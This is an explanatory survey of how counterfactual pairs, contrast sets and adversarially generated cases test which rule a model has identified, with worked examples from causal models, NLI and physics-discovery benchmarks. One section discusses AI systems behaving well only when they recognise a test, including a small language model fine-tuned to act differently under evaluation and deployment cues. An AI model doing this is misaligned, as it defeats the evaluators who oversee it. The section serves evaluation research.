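# Counterfactual and adversarially generated benchmarks for testing what a model has identified

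## Why held-out accuracy cannot show what a model has identified

A benchmark is a fixed collection of test cases with known answers, which researchers use to compare models and to judge whether a model is fit for some purpose. Most benchmarks use a held-out test, in which the builder gathers examples, sets a random share aside, trains a model on the rest, and counts how many of the set-aside examples the model gets right. The test examples therefore come from the same distribution as the training data. Builders of counterfactual and adversarially generated benchmarks instead edit cases, or search for new ones, so that a model that learned the intended rule and a model that learned some other rule will give different answers.

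*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes a held-out score's guarantee as a contract about a model's aggregate performance on future data from the training distribution. That may be enough for a machine that reads postcodes off the same kind of envelope year after year. But the contract covers only average performance on that distribution, so two rules that give the same answers there earn the same score, however differently they behave elsewhere.

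### Identification, underspecification and shortcuts

A rival explanation is a rule or model that fits the training and held-out data as well as the intended one but gives a different answer to some other question. An equivalence class is the set of explanations that a given kind of evidence cannot distinguish. For example, the pairs of numbers that satisfy x + y = 10, such as 4 and 6 or 9 and 1, form an equivalence class. The equation identifies the sum, which is the same for every pair, but not x, which varies from pair to pair.

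A trained model has identified a rule or quantity if every alternative that fits the available evidence equally well gives the same answers to the questions at issue. Identification therefore depends on both the evidence and the question, so a model can have identified enough for one use and too little for another. Stith, Rahmani and Cresswell (2026) formalize this for causal data in *Causal Foundation Models*. Two accounts of how the data arise, P₁ and P₂, are equivalent when they imply the same distribution of observations. A quantity g is identifiable when g(P₁) = g(P₂) for every equivalent pair. If g is not identifiable, more observations of the same kind will not determine its value, "no matter how much data is available".

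A training procedure is underspecified when it can return many models with equal held-out scores but different behaviour elsewhere. Often the models differ in how much they rely on a shortcut, a feature that predicts the right answer in the training data but is not what makes it right. D'Amour and colleagues cite a classifier for photographs of skin lesions that relied heavily on surgical ink, because doctors had drawn around the lesions they judged cancerous. Ink is good evidence of cancer in those photographs, but not in a clinic where the classifier is supposed to help the doctor make that judgement, because the doctor has not yet marked the lesion.

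### Predicting, intervening, and asking what would have happened

Causal questions come in three kinds, each more demanding than the one before. Stith and colleagues use an old example to distinguish the first two, prediction and intervention. European regions with more storks also have higher birth rates, so a model can predict births from storks quite well. If the same model were used to predict what would happen if a government doubled the number of storks, it would wrongly forecast a baby boom. Intervening changes something in the world, so a correlation that is useful for prediction may be useless for working out the effects of an intervention.

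*Counterfactual World Models* (2026) explains counterfactual answers with the example of a boat that picks a heading while a hidden current pushes it. A prediction estimates where the boat is likely to end up, given how its pilot usually steers. An interventional answer estimates where it would end up, averaged over the currents it might meet, if someone imposed a particular heading. A counterfactual answer starts from a completed voyage, with a known heading and arrival point, and estimates where the boat would have arrived on another heading *in the same current*. A good answer has to use what the observed arrival reveals about that current.

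A structural causal model makes the three kinds of question precise. It is a set of equations that specify how each variable arises from its causes and from unobserved noise. Intervening on a variable means replacing its equation with a constant. Computing a counterfactual takes three steps: inferring the noise from the observed case (abduction), replacing the equation (action), and running the model again with the noise held at its inferred value (prediction).

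### Two models that no score can separate

*Counterfactual (Non-)identifiability of Learned SCMs* (Nasr-Esfahany and Kıcıman, 2023) gives two structural causal models simple enough to work through by hand. In both, a variable T is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the noise U is uniform between 0 and 1 and independent of T. Both models set Y = U when T = 1. When T = 0, one sets Y = U − 1 (the shift model) and the other sets Y = −U (the mirror model).

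When T = 1, both models produce values of Y spread evenly from 0 to 1. When T = 0, one model produces U − 1 and the other produces −U, and both are spread evenly from −1 to 0. The pairs (T, Y) therefore have the same distribution under the two models. Because the two models assign the same probability density to any given observation, they tie on every test case, not just on average. Any held-out score computed from T and Y will therefore be the same for both, however many test cases are used.

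A randomised experiment could not distinguish the two models either, because T is already set by a coin flip independent of U, as it would be in a randomised trial. In both models, moving T from 0 to 1 has an average effect of exactly 1 (the mean of Y rises from −0.5 to 0.5). The models differ only in the effect on individual cases. Y rises by exactly 1 in every case under the shift model, but by 2U, which ranges from 0 to 2, under the mirror model.

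In one observed case, T = 0 and Y = −0.3, and the two models disagree about what Y would have been with T = 1. Under the shift model, U − 1 = −0.3, so U was 0.7 and Y would have been 0.7. Under the mirror model, −U = −0.3, so U was 0.3 and Y would have been 0.3. At least one of these answers is badly wrong, and we cannot tell which from the data.

An assumption from outside the data can settle the question. Nasr-Esfahany and Kıcıman prove that if the noise U is a single number, and Y always rises with U (or always falls) whatever the value of T, then under mild smoothness conditions every model that meets these conditions and fits the data gives the same counterfactuals. The mirror model breaks the assumption, since its Y rises with U when T = 1 and falls when T = 0. Both models fit the data, so the assumption has to be justified by knowledge of the process. If it is, we can discard the mirror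 model and answer 0.7.

With two or more noise variables, the theorem no longer applies, and the same paper shows how easily rival models then arise. If the noise is a pair of independent standard Gaussian variables, rotating it about its centre leaves its distribution unchanged. A rival model can therefore rotate the noise for some values of T and not others without changing the observed distribution, but the rotation changes which counterfactual outcome is paired with each actual outcome. Foster, Vezér and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Mixture of Posteriors for Counterfactual Inference, Data Integration and Fairness*, encountered the same rotation when predicting how an untreated cell would have looked under treatment. They recover identifiability by assuming, among other things, that the hidden variable is not Gaussian and has no linear symmetry of this sort.

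Physics can also supply the missing assumption. When action and disturbance act as separate forces over a short time, as the boat's engine and the current do, *Counterfactual World Models* adds the difference between the model's predictions for the two headings to the observed outcome. On four simulated systems, the predictions explained 38–46% of the variation in the true counterfactual outcomes without this correction and 86–96% with it, with no retraining. The method fails when this assumption is false, for instance when a worn motor delivers only a fraction of what the pilot commands.

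Poinsot, Panayiotou and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, trained a current method for estimating counterfactuals on data from each of Nasr-Esfahany and Kıcıman's two models. The method settled on the same model every time, and made large errors whenever the other was true. Agreement between repeated training runs is therefore weak evidence of identification, since the method may favor one answer regardless of which is true. This matters in practice because deep generative models now often replace the equations of a structural causal model. *Counterfactual Identifiability via Dynamic Optimal Transport* (2025) objects that without identification, their output supports statistical prediction but no causal claim.

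### Three causes of a wrong answer

When a model gives a wrong answer on a new kind of case, the error may have any of three causes, each needing a different remedy.

Even unlimited evidence may not settle the question, as with the shift and mirror models. *Counterfactual World Models* rules out limited data, imperfect optimisation and too small a network as causes of the ambiguity, so even a perfect learner would face it.

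A model may also learn the wrong rule even when the training data distinguish it from the right one. *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (McCoy, Min and Linzen, 2019) studied natural language inference, in which a model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first. One shortcut is to answer "it follows" whenever all the words of the second sentence appear in the first. MNLI, the standard dataset for the task, contains counterexamples, but apparently too few to prevent models from learning the shortcut. McCoy and colleagues trained BERT, an early language model from Google, on MNLI 100 times, changing only the starting weights of the final classifier and the order of the examples. Held-out accuracy stayed between 83.6% and 84.8%. They then tested the models on pairs such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", where the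 second sentence does not follow from the first. Accuracy on these pairs ranged from 0.0% to 66.2%, while guessing would give 50%. A model that always uses the word-overlap shortcut scores zero here, because it answers "it follows" every time.

The last possibility is that the model lacks the skill. Its error then does not reflect a choice between rules, because it has no adequate rule to apply. All 100 of these models failed on the same 526 of the 9,815 held-out examples. Some of those examples require counting or knowledge of how long a forearm is. Others look mislabelled, which is a fault in the test.

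Testing a model on more held-out data does not change the model, so it fixes none of the three problems, but it can help expose them to different degrees. Missing skill is easy to detect because the model fails on ordinary cases, and a larger sample measures the failure more exactly. A badly chosen rule shows up only as often as it disagrees with the intended rule within the distribution. If a shortcut and the intended rule disagree on one case in a thousand, they differ on about ten cases in a test set the size of MNLI's. That is 0.1 percentage points, while the sampling error on a score of 84% is nearly 0.4 points. A large enough test would detect the difference, and training on the extra cases instead might even remove it. When the evidence cannot settle the question, using more of the same data for testing or training does not help, and the model needs a different kind of evidence or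 a further assumption.

Whether a question is unanswerable or a rule was badly chosen depends on what one counts as evidence. D'Amour and colleagues give an example from epidemiology. In the standard model of an epidemic, β is the rate at which infected people pass the disease on and D is the number of days they stay infectious. Early on, when nearly everyone is still susceptible, infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D, and the case counts reveal little beyond that rate. The values β = 0.3 with D = 10 and β = 0.7 with D = 2 both give growth of 0.2 a day and the same early curve. But the model predicts that about 30% of the population will be infected at the peak for the first pair, and under 5% for the second. More counts from the early weeks barely help to distinguish the two pairs, but counts from later weeks, or a separate study of how long patients stay infectious, would do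 so.

### Retraining as a test for underspecification

In 2020, D'Amour and colleagues turned scattered observations of this sort into an experimental design, and much of today's vocabulary comes from their study. They ran each of several training procedures of the kind used in real products repeatedly, changing only something arbitrary, usually the random seed (the number that fixes the starting weights and the order of the examples). They checked that the resulting models had nearly equal held-out scores. Then they gave all the models a stress test, an evaluation on inputs chosen to probe one requirement, and looked at how much the results varied.

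The spread among the retrained models matters more than any general fall in accuracy. If the training data directly reward a shortcut, as with the ink, every retrained model should show the same defect, which D'Amour and colleagues call a structural failure. If the models diverge, the data did not determine which solution they would learn, and the differences are due to chance.

Fifty copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, averaged 75.9% on held-out photographs from the ImageNet collection, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same photographs, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points, though with altered brightness the standard deviation was only 0.3 points. A model's held-out score gave little indication of how it would do on the altered photographs. Language models showed a similar pattern. Five separately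 pretrained copies of the language model BERT were each fine-tuned 20 times, producing 100 models that rate how similar two sentences are. The models matched human ratings about equally well, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.90. But the correlation between their ratings and the share of women in each profession ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, so some models relied on gender stereotypes far more than others, and accuracy on the task evidently did not require them to.

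D'Amour and colleagues sort stress tests into three types:

- A *stratified* test splits ordinary test data into groups and compares the scores. They did this with a classifier of skin conditions, by skin type, and found more variation between retrained models within some skin types than overall, though only for one type did it look like more than sampling noise.
- A *shifted* test draws its cases from a distribution that differs from the training data in some specific way. The pixelated photographs are one.
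- A *contrastive* test works on single examples. It modifies an input and checks whether the output changes as it should. The stereotype test compared "a woman is walking" with "a doctor is walking", then swapped in "a man".

Retraining samples only a small part of the equivalence class, as the study itself notes, so although a wide spread proves underspecification, a narrow one does little to rule it out. The same caution applies to more recent work on language models, which is on the whole more reassuring. *PolyPythias* (2025) compares 50 pretraining runs at five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, and reports highly consistent training across seeds, with a few outlier runs. In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) found that the word-by-word predictions of larger models diverge and then converge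 again late in training, while those of smaller models never reconverge. Frequent words and function words converged more reliably than rare words and content words. Larger scale probably makes the result depend less on the seed, but the models may still not have converged on the intended rule, because repeated runs can agree and all be wrong, as Poinsot and colleagues' experiment shows.

### Pairs and searched-for cases

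Benchmark builders can address this limit of held-out accuracy by constructing counterfactual pairs, each made of two test cases that differ in one chosen respect and have known answers, instead of taking test cases as they come. For example, "The doctor was paid by the actor" implies "The actor paid the doctor" but not "The doctor paid the actor". Swapping the nouns in the implied sentence is a label-changing edit, after which the correct answer should change. Replacing "doctor" with "dentist" throughout is a label-preserving edit, after which the answer should stay the same. A model that relies on word overlap will answer "it follows" both before and after the swap, so it gets exactly one of the two cases right. Builders therefore usually score by pair consistency, the share of pairs in which the model answers every member correctly.

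"Counterfactual" has a looser sense for sentence pairs than it had for the boat. The builder of a pair intervenes on the input and determines the right answer from the meaning of the words, with no hidden noise to recover. Poinsot and colleagues point out that no real dataset records what would have happened to a particular patient or voyage. If a case has T = 0 and Y = −0.3, its outcome under T = 1 is known only if the builder wrote the equations that generate the data.

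An adversarially generated case comes from a search for inputs on which a model fails or on which rival models disagree. Nasr-Esfahany and Kıcıman's version, for example, trains a second model to fit the data as well as the first while disagreeing with it as much as possible. A case found by searching against a single model may expose a weakness specific to one training run. In a simplified neural network that D'Amour and colleagues analysed mathematically, a small shift in the inputs, chosen against one trained model, tripled that model's error but barely affected another model with the same held-out error.

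| | Held-out test | Counterfactual pairs | Adversarially generated cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the cases come from | A random share of the data that also supplied the training examples | An editor, human or program, who changes one chosen respect of a case and establishes both answers | A search for inputs on which a model fails or rival models disagree |
| What the score estimates | Accuracy on future cases from the same source | How reliably the model's answers change, or hold, as they should under that edit | Accuracy on the kind of case this search turns up |
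| What it cannot say | Which of the rules that fit the source the model follows | How the model behaves under edits nobody made | How often such failures occur in ordinary use |

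## Deciding which rival explanations the test must tell apart

To work out what a benchmark could show before building any test cases, the builder can state the claim about the model, list the rival explanations that fit the existing data, and write down the answer each one predicts for each planned case. The benchmark cannot distinguish explanations that predict the same answer on every case, however many models the builder runs. If the claim is true under one of these explanations and false under another, the benchmark cannot settle it.

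### Four rules and two mismatched cases

Suppose a model must answer yes or no, and the right answer is yes exactly when the intended cue A is present. In the training data, a shortcut B appears exactly when A does. With the skin photographs, A would be the look of a cancerous lesion and B the surgical ink around it. Every training photograph then has both cues or neither, so the training data don't determine the answer when only A or only B is present. A rule could give either answer in each of those two cases, so exactly four fixed rules that use only these cues fit the data perfectly: "A", "B", "A and B", and "A or B".

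| Rule the model may have learned | Answer when A appears without B | Answer when B appears without A |
|---|---|---|
| A (intended) | yes | no |
| B | no | yes |
| A and B | no | no |
| A or B | yes | yes |

If the builder tests only cancerous lesions without ink, a yes is consistent with both "A" and "A or B", and a no with both "B" and "A and B". More photographs of the same kind would not narrow this down. Adding harmless lesions with ink singles out one rule, because no two rows of the table are the same. But the builder has to score the two kinds of photograph separately. "A and B" and "A or B" both get 50% overall, but the first misses cancers without ink and the second labels harmless lesions with ink as cancer.

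The number of cases the builder needs depends on the claim. To claim that the model uses A at all, a yes on an unmarked cancer is enough, since both rules consistent with that answer use A. To claim that the model ignores B, the builder needs both kinds of case, because only one of the four rules, "A", ignores B.

The number of rival rules grows quickly with the number of cues. If a third cue, C, also always agrees with A in training, there are eight combinations of cues, and training settles the answer for two. The other six, where the cues disagree, allow 2⁶ = 64 rules. To single out "A", the test must include all six, because for any case it omits, some rule differs from "A" only there. With ten cues, it would need 1,022 cases. If the builder assumes that the model relies on a single cue, one case with A and none of the others is enough, however many cues there are. That result holds only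 if the assumption does, so the builder should report both.

### Auditing a protocol by looking for collisions

Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Local Accuracy*, turn this exercise into a formal audit that needs no model runs. They define a collision as a pair of behaviours that give the same answers on every planned observation, although only one has the claimed property. They prove that the planned observations identify the property exactly when there are no collisions. If two behaviours collide, any scoring method must give both the same verdict, which is wrong for one of them. If there are no collisions, behaviours that give the same answers either all have the property or all lack it, so the answers determine the verdict.

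The example is a set of logic puzzles. A model reads some facts and rules and decides whether a statement is true, false or unknown, while a solver program computes the correct answer. Each puzzle has an original version, a "target" version with an edit that changes the correct answer, and a "sham" version with an edit that doesn't. The model answers with one of three letters, which can be assigned to the answers in six ways. The experimenters can either let the model write its letter or compare the probabilities it gives to the three letters. Three versions, six letter assignments and two ways of reading the answer give 36 possible observations per puzzle.

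The claim under test is that a model answers the original correctly, changes its answer correctly after the target edit, and keeps it after the sham edit, under every lettering and both ways of reading the answer. Luo and colleagues wrote seven simple artificial policies, only one of which has this property. Of the other six, one never changes its answer, one changes it after any edit, one always picks the same letter, and one updates correctly only under some letterings. The remaining two succeed or fail depending on how the experimenters read the answer. The audit then counts how many of the seven a given protocol can separate.

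| What the protocol observes | Observations per puzzle | Groups it can separate | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original version only | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Target version added | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Sham version added | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Second way of reading the answer added | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| All six letterings added | 36 | 7 | 0 |

Dropping any one of the four additions from the full protocol brings back at least one collision. For instance, without the sham version, the policy that changes its answer after any edit looks perfect.

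However, the audit needs far fewer than all 36 observations. To find the smallest adequate protocol, Luo and colleagues list the observations on which each faulty policy differs from the ideal one, then look for the smallest set that includes at least one observation from every list. In the four-rule example, "A and B" differs from "A" only when A appears alone, and "A or B" differs from "A" only when B appears alone, so the test needs both of these cases. For the seven policies, two observations are enough, and 26 different pairs work. Each pair combines a target version with the answer read one way and a sham version with the answer read the other way, so the builder needs both edits and both readings but not every combination of them.

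Luo and colleagues acknowledge that these numbers hold only for the seven policies on their list. A protocol of two observations gives little protection against policies nobody thought to list. One unlisted policy is to answer "unknown" whenever the surface features of a target edit appear. A model using this policy could have passed the first experiment without following the logic, because the target and sham edits differ in length and wording, and the target edit always made the correct answer "unknown".

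Luo and colleagues also tested two small language models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, on puzzles balanced over the six possible changes of answer. The models got 62.0% of the originals right, but got the original, target and sham versions all right only 32.4% of the time. Results from the first experiment suggest that they failed mostly on the targets. When a model had answered the original correctly in that experiment, it kept its answer after 91.8% of the sham edits but made the required change after only 16.8% of the target edits. This is close to the behavior of the artificial policy that never changes its answer, and testing on original puzzles alone cannot distinguish that policy from the ideal one.

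### How many perturbations it takes to identify the inputs a system uses

Listing the rival explanations works when there are a few distinct behaviours to compare. But a system often depends on its inputs to some degree, and there are infinitely many possible degrees. *One Perturbation Is Not Enough* (Khanbayov, Sohail and colleagues, 2026) addresses this case for tests that multiply an input by a known factor and measure how the output responds.

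In their example, a model watches a video of a droplet falling past a ruler and reports the droplet's speed. Let m be the number of pixels the droplet moves per frame, and c the number of millimetres per pixel according to the ruler. At a fixed frame rate, the true speed is proportional to m × c. The analysis assumes that the model's report has the form

report = K · m^θ₁ · c^θ₂

where K is a constant and the exponents θ₁ and θ₂ record how strongly the report depends on each input. An exponent of zero means that the model ignores that input. A model that really measures the speed has exponents (1, 1), and one that always gives the same number has (0, 0).

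Now multiply m by a₁ and c by a₂, and let r be the new report divided by the old one. K and the original values of m and c cancel, so that r = a₁^θ₁ · a₂^θ₂. Taking logarithms gives

log r = θ₁ log a₁ + θ₂ log a₂

This is one linear equation in two unknowns, so it has infinitely many solutions, and one perturbation cannot determine both exponents.

Two perturbations can determine both exponents, θ₁ and θ₂, if they are different enough. The experimenters can relabel the ruler so that c is multiplied by b while the droplet's movement in pixels stays the same. Then log r = θ₂ log b, which determines θ₂ but not θ₁. They can also enlarge the whole frame by a factor s. The droplet then moves s times as many pixels, but each pixel stands for 1/s as many millimetres, so log r = (θ₁ − θ₂) log s. This determines only the difference between the exponents, but adding θ₂ from the relabelling gives θ₁.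 With b = s = 2, four simple systems respond as follows.

| What the system does | (θ₁, θ₂) | Change in the report when the ruler's values double | Change in the report when the frame doubles in size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measures the speed | (1, 1) | × 2 | × 1 |
| Tracks the droplet and ignores the ruler | (1, 0) | × 1 | × 2 |
| Reads the ruler and ignores the droplet | (0, 1) | × 2 | × ½ |
| Always gives the same number | (0, 0) | × 1 | × 1 |

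As with the four rules, neither test alone separates all the explanations, but the two together do. Enlargement is a label-preserving edit because the true speed stays the same. Alone, it cannot distinguish a system that measures correctly from one that ignores the video.

The general condition follows from the same equation. Each perturbation corresponds to a vector of logarithms, (log a₁, log a₂), which is (0, log b) for the relabelling and (log s, −log s) for the enlargement. The two equations have a single solution exactly when these vectors do not lie along the same line. Their determinant, −log b · log s, is then nonzero, which means that b and s both differ from 1. For n inputs, the vectors must span the n-dimensional space of inputs, which takes at least n perturbations. If they do not span it, two systems tie whenever the difference between their exponents is at right angles to every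 perturbation vector. Relabelling the ruler by a factor of ten instead of two lengthens the vector without changing its direction, so the effect may be easier to see, but the same systems remain tied.

Here too, a narrower claim needs less evidence. Relabelling alone determines θ₂, so it is enough to find out whether the model uses the ruler, but not to show that the model measures the speed.

All this depends on the assumed form of the report. Khanbayov and colleagues prove that the ratio r is independent of the inputs' starting values only for systems of this form. If a system adds its inputs, for example, the effect of doubling one depends on how large the other was, and no exponent describes it. The paper's experiment also perturbed a third input, the frame rate stated in the prompt, and tested one model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, with all three perturbations. Halving the ruler's values multiplied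 the reported speed by 0.79 on average, which implies θ₂ = 0.33. Doubling them multiplied it by 0.81, which implies θ₂ = −0.31. No single exponent fits both results, so the theorem does not apply to this model.

The raw answers are easier to understand, since the model reported 1.5 metres per second on 214 of 243 occasions. (A blind baseline measures what such a system would score without reading the input.) Repeating the relabelling at a second size could not have helped to separate systems that fit the assumed form, but it was still worth doing because it showed that this model does not fit that form.

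### When no permitted experiment can decide

In an interactive benchmark the model chooses its own experiments, so the builder has to ask what any permitted experiment could reveal. *DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, 2026) contains 22 simulated worlds with unfamiliar laws of motion, 11 of which are published. A language model places particles in a world, watches how they move, and submits a written explanation of the law and a program that predicts the particles' motion. The program is scored on the trajectories of held-out particles, and another language model grades the explanation against a rubric written by experts. To pass a world, the submission needs a normalized trajectory error below 0.1 and an explanation grade of at least 0.9 out of 1.

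The strongest models passed only about half the worlds, and the model with the lowest trajectory error did not give the best explanations. Wiemann and colleagues take this mismatch as a sign that the model tended to fit the data without revising its view of the physics. But a model might also predict accurately and explain poorly because its experiments could not have distinguished the graded explanation from a rival.

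To separate these possibilities, *LLM-IDEA* (Shetty and Braga-Neto, 2026) calculates how much each prediction changes when each unknown constant changes slightly, a method that generalizes the log-perturbation vectors. If some combination of changes leaves every prediction the same, the data cannot determine that combination. In a standard example from pharmacology, a patient swallows a drug, and its concentration in the blood depends on the fraction absorbed, F, and the volume it spreads through, V, only through the ratio F/V. Taking four times as many blood samples or following the patient for three days instead of one does not separate F from V. Injecting the drug into a vein separates them because all of the drug then reaches the blood, so F is known to be 1.

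So when an agent stops improving, it may have enough data but not have found the answer yet, or it may need a better experiment of the same kind, or a different kind of experiment. However, the calculation compares an explanation only with others close to it. In the drug example, swapping the rates of absorption and elimination and adjusting F to match gives exactly the same curve, but the calculation does not detect this more distant rival.

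For DiscoverPhysics, Shetty and Braga-Neto examined the claims that each public world's rubric requires for a top grade. Where the rubric requires the value of a constant, they calculated how precisely an agent could estimate it within 16 rounds of experiments. Where it requires one mechanism rather than another, they fitted the alternative to 65 permitted experiments and checked whether the difference would exceed the noise in any of them. They then compared these findings with published results for 13 models. The last two columns below count model-world pairs, averaged over five runs.

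| Verdict | Worlds | Combinations with accurate trajectories | Of these, explanation grade below 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-identifiable: no permitted experiment can settle some graded claim | 2 (*fractional*, *circle*) | 15 | 15 |
| Resolvable, but only by experiments other than the default one | 3 (*extra_dimensions*, *gravity*, *yukawa*) | 22 | 14 |
| Identifiable | 5 (*hubble*, *ether*, *oscillator*, *coulomb*, *dark_matter*) | 9 | 5 |
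| Audit unfinished | 1 (*three_species*) | 1 | 0 |

In the two non-identifiable worlds, the rubric gives top marks for attributing the force to a "fractional Laplacian", a mathematical operator with a parameter α, and lower marks for calling it an ordinary power law. But this operator produces a power-law force, which falls off with distance r as 1/r^(3−2α), or 1/r² when α = 0.5. No measurement can distinguish two descriptions of the same force, just as no choice between options can reveal whether the same constant has been added to every reward.

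The trajectory score cannot separate them either, because the held-out trajectories come from experiments that the agent could have run itself. Two explanations that agree on every permitted experiment also agree on the held-out ones, so they earn the same score. A high trajectory score is no evidence that the agent has chosen correctly between them. Only the explanation grade can penalize the "wrong" choice, and it then penalizes the agent for failing to make a distinction that its data could not support.

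In the resolvable worlds, by contrast, the agent can be at fault for its choice of experiments. In the *extra_dimensions* world, the agent should find the size of a hidden dimension to within 0.30. The default experiment gives a standard error of 1.19, while a better one gives 0.026. Only five of the 65 experiments that Shetty and Braga-Neto tried can determine the size precisely enough. All six models with accurate trajectories in this world had low explanation grades.

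The difference between 15 failures out of 15 and 5 out of 9 is statistically significant (p = 0.012), but the evidence is weaker than that figure suggests. Eleven of the 15 come from the *fractional* world, whose rubric also wrongly describes the force as decaying more slowly than usual. The simulated force decays faster, so an accurate description could lose marks for that reason too. The verdicts were also hard to predict. Shetty and Braga-Neto registered predictions for nine worlds and got two wrong, expecting *gravity* and *yukawa* to be identifiable with the default experiment. Identifiable worlds can still be hard. In *dark_matter*, the data are sufficient to settle every graded claim, yet the best explanation grade was 0.56 and the trajectory errors were the largest of all, which suggests a lack of skill. Wiemann and colleagues' interpretation may well be right for worlds like *hubble*,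 but it does not follow from low explanation grades in *fractional* or *circle*.

### When behaviour may depend on being tested

Under each rival explanation so far, the model follows the same rule in the test as in ordinary use. Suppose we add a fifth rule to the original four: "follow A during a test, and B otherwise". This rule gives the right answer on both mismatched cases. Being tested is a third cue under this rule, and because it is present in every test case, no test case can show what the model does without it.

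Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, states the resulting limit as a theorem about alignment, meaning whether a system behaves as its developers intend in all situations and not just in the ones they test. The theorem has three assumptions:

- The evaluator observes behaviour in only finitely many situations.
- The system's behaviour may depend on something it can observe that is correlated with being tested, such as the format of the prompts.
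- At least two of the possible explanations of the system agree on everything the evaluator observes and differ elsewhere.

Under these assumptions, no test based on the observed behaviour can tell the two explanations apart, for the same reason that no score could distinguish between the shift and mirror models.

The third assumption matters most, because the conclusion follows immediately once we grant that such a pair exists. The assumption is hard to avoid when a system's behaviour can depend on whether it is being tested. A builder who suspects an ordinary shortcut can rule it out by adding a mismatched case. But a system that recognises tests will behave well on the added case too, so some such rival survives however many recognisable tests the builder adds. The theorem also covers a model that has merely come to depend on the format of the test prompts, without any intention to deceive.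 It shows that passing does not rule out misbehaviour, not that a system that passes is likely to misbehave.

Santos-Grueiro illustrates the problem with two simulated agents that cross a grid containing lava. Guardrails always surround the bridge in the test layouts, but only half the time in ordinary use. One agent avoids lava everywhere, and the other takes risky shortcuts when it sees few guardrails. Over 100,000 test episodes each, the first agent failed 0.009% of the time and the second 0.008%. In ordinary use, the first failed 0.024% of the time and the second 48.4%. A few test layouts without guardrails would have exposed the second agent. The limit therefore matters when the evaluator does not know which cue distinguishes the test from ordinary use, or cannot remove it.

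Removing such cues weakens the limit, and Santos-Grueiro gives a bound on how much. Let I be the mutual information between what the system can observe and whether it is in a test, measured in nats (units based on natural logarithms). The probability of any action can differ between testing and ordinary use by at most √(2I). If I is zero, the system behaves the same way in both, so the test is in effect a sample of ordinary use and the usual guarantee of a held-out test applies, though a finite sample can still miss rare failures. I can be as high as about 0.69 nats, since there are only two possibilities to distinguish, but even at 0.02 the bound allows a difference of 20 percentage points. Guaranteeing a difference below one in a thousand requires I to be under 0.0000005.

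One could instead assume that the system has not learned a rule that depends on being tested, which is reasonable for a system too simple to represent its context but not for a language model. Santos-Grueiro fine-tuned a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, on about 1,500 examples to print one label when the prompt announced an evaluation and another when it announced deployment. On new requests with the same announcements, it chose the right label every time. This result counts against a possible argument that such a rule is unlikely because training favours simple rules and this one has an extra condition.

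This shows that a model can easily learn such a rule when its training data contain it, but not whether ordinary training would produce one. The learned rule also depended heavily on the wording of the announcements. Across 2,880 cases with reworded announcements, the model gave the right label in only 15.9% and printed no valid label in two thirds. Varying a test's wording may therefore expose a model that relies on particular phrases, although a system that recognised tests in a more general way would be harder to detect.

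Internal activations could also distinguish two systems that give the same answers in every test, since the systems may compute those answers differently. The evaluator would then need to know which internal differences predict different behaviour outside the test, and Santos-Grueiro does not claim that current interpretability tools are reliable enough to show this.

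## Building counterfactual pairs and establishing their correct answers

After deciding which explanations a test has to separate, its builders must write the cases and establish the correct answer to each. Establishing the answers is usually harder. Swapping a word in a sentence is easy, but if the recorded answer to the new sentence is wrong, the test penalizes models that answer correctly.

### Why a benchmark needs both kinds of edit

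An edit can change the correct label, to test whether a model responds to relevant features, or preserve it, to test whether the model ignores irrelevant ones. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) applies both kinds of edit to a sentence from MATRES, a dataset about the order of events in news stories: "Colonel Collins followed a normal progression once she was picked as a NASA astronaut." In this sentence, Collins was picked before she followed the normal progression. Moving the "once" clause to the front keeps that order, so the correct answer stays the same. Replacing "once" with "before" reverses the order and changes the answer.

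Suppose a model has to name the earlier event, and it has learned one of three faulty rules.

| Rule | Original sentence | "Once" clause moved to the front | "Before" instead of "once" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct reading | picked | picked | followed |
| Being picked always comes first | picked | picked | picked |
| With "once", the event mentioned second came first; with "before", the event mentioned first did | picked | followed | followed |
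| Events happened in the order of mention | followed | picked | followed |

A model that always picks the same event as the earlier one passes the label-preserving pair (the original and the reordered sentence) but fails the label-changing one. A model that has learned how the conjunction works only in the middle of a sentence passes the label-changing pair but fails the label-preserving one. A model that follows the order-of-mention rule gets two of the three sentences right but fails both pairs.

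Real systems make both sorts of mistake. A program built for MATRES scored 73.2% on the original sentences, 66.5% after edits to the order of mention, and 60.0% after edits to words like "once". Benign edits, which change only the wording, also serve as a control in scoring.

Edits that preserve the correct answer are easier to automate than edits that change it. Software can paraphrase a sentence by translating it into another language and back, which usually leaves the answer the same. But software that could reliably change the answer to any text would have to distinguish texts with one answer from texts with another, so it could already do the task. Gardner and colleagues therefore suggest automating the easy edits and having people concentrate on the ones that change the answer.

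### Expert editors

Gardner and colleagues define a contrast set as a group of cases clustered around one original test case, most of them with a different correct answer from the original. Researchers in natural language processing built contrast sets for ten existing datasets, and in most instances they had built the original dataset themselves. For each dataset, they listed the phenomena it was supposed to test, then edited cases from its test set to vary those phenomena.

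They kept the edits small so that any accidental cue in the original case would probably remain after the answer changed. A model that relies on the cue then has to get one of the two cases wrong. They also kept models out of the editing process, because an editor who sees a model's answers tends to start targeting that model's particular weaknesses.

The results below are from 2020, for models then at or near the state of the art. All scores are percentages, but the measure differs between datasets, so scores are only comparable within a row. The last column gives pair consistency over whole contrast sets, including the originals.

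| Dataset and task | Original cases | Edited cases | Whole set correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| NLVR2: is a sentence true of two photographs? | 76.4 | 61.1 | 30.1 |
| IMDb: is a film review positive? | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 |
| MATRES: which event came first? | 73.2 | 63.3 | 40.6 |
| UD English: what does a phrase attach to? | 64.7 | 46.0 | 17.3 |
| PERSPECTRUM: is an argument for or against a claim? | 90.3 | 85.7 | 78.8 |
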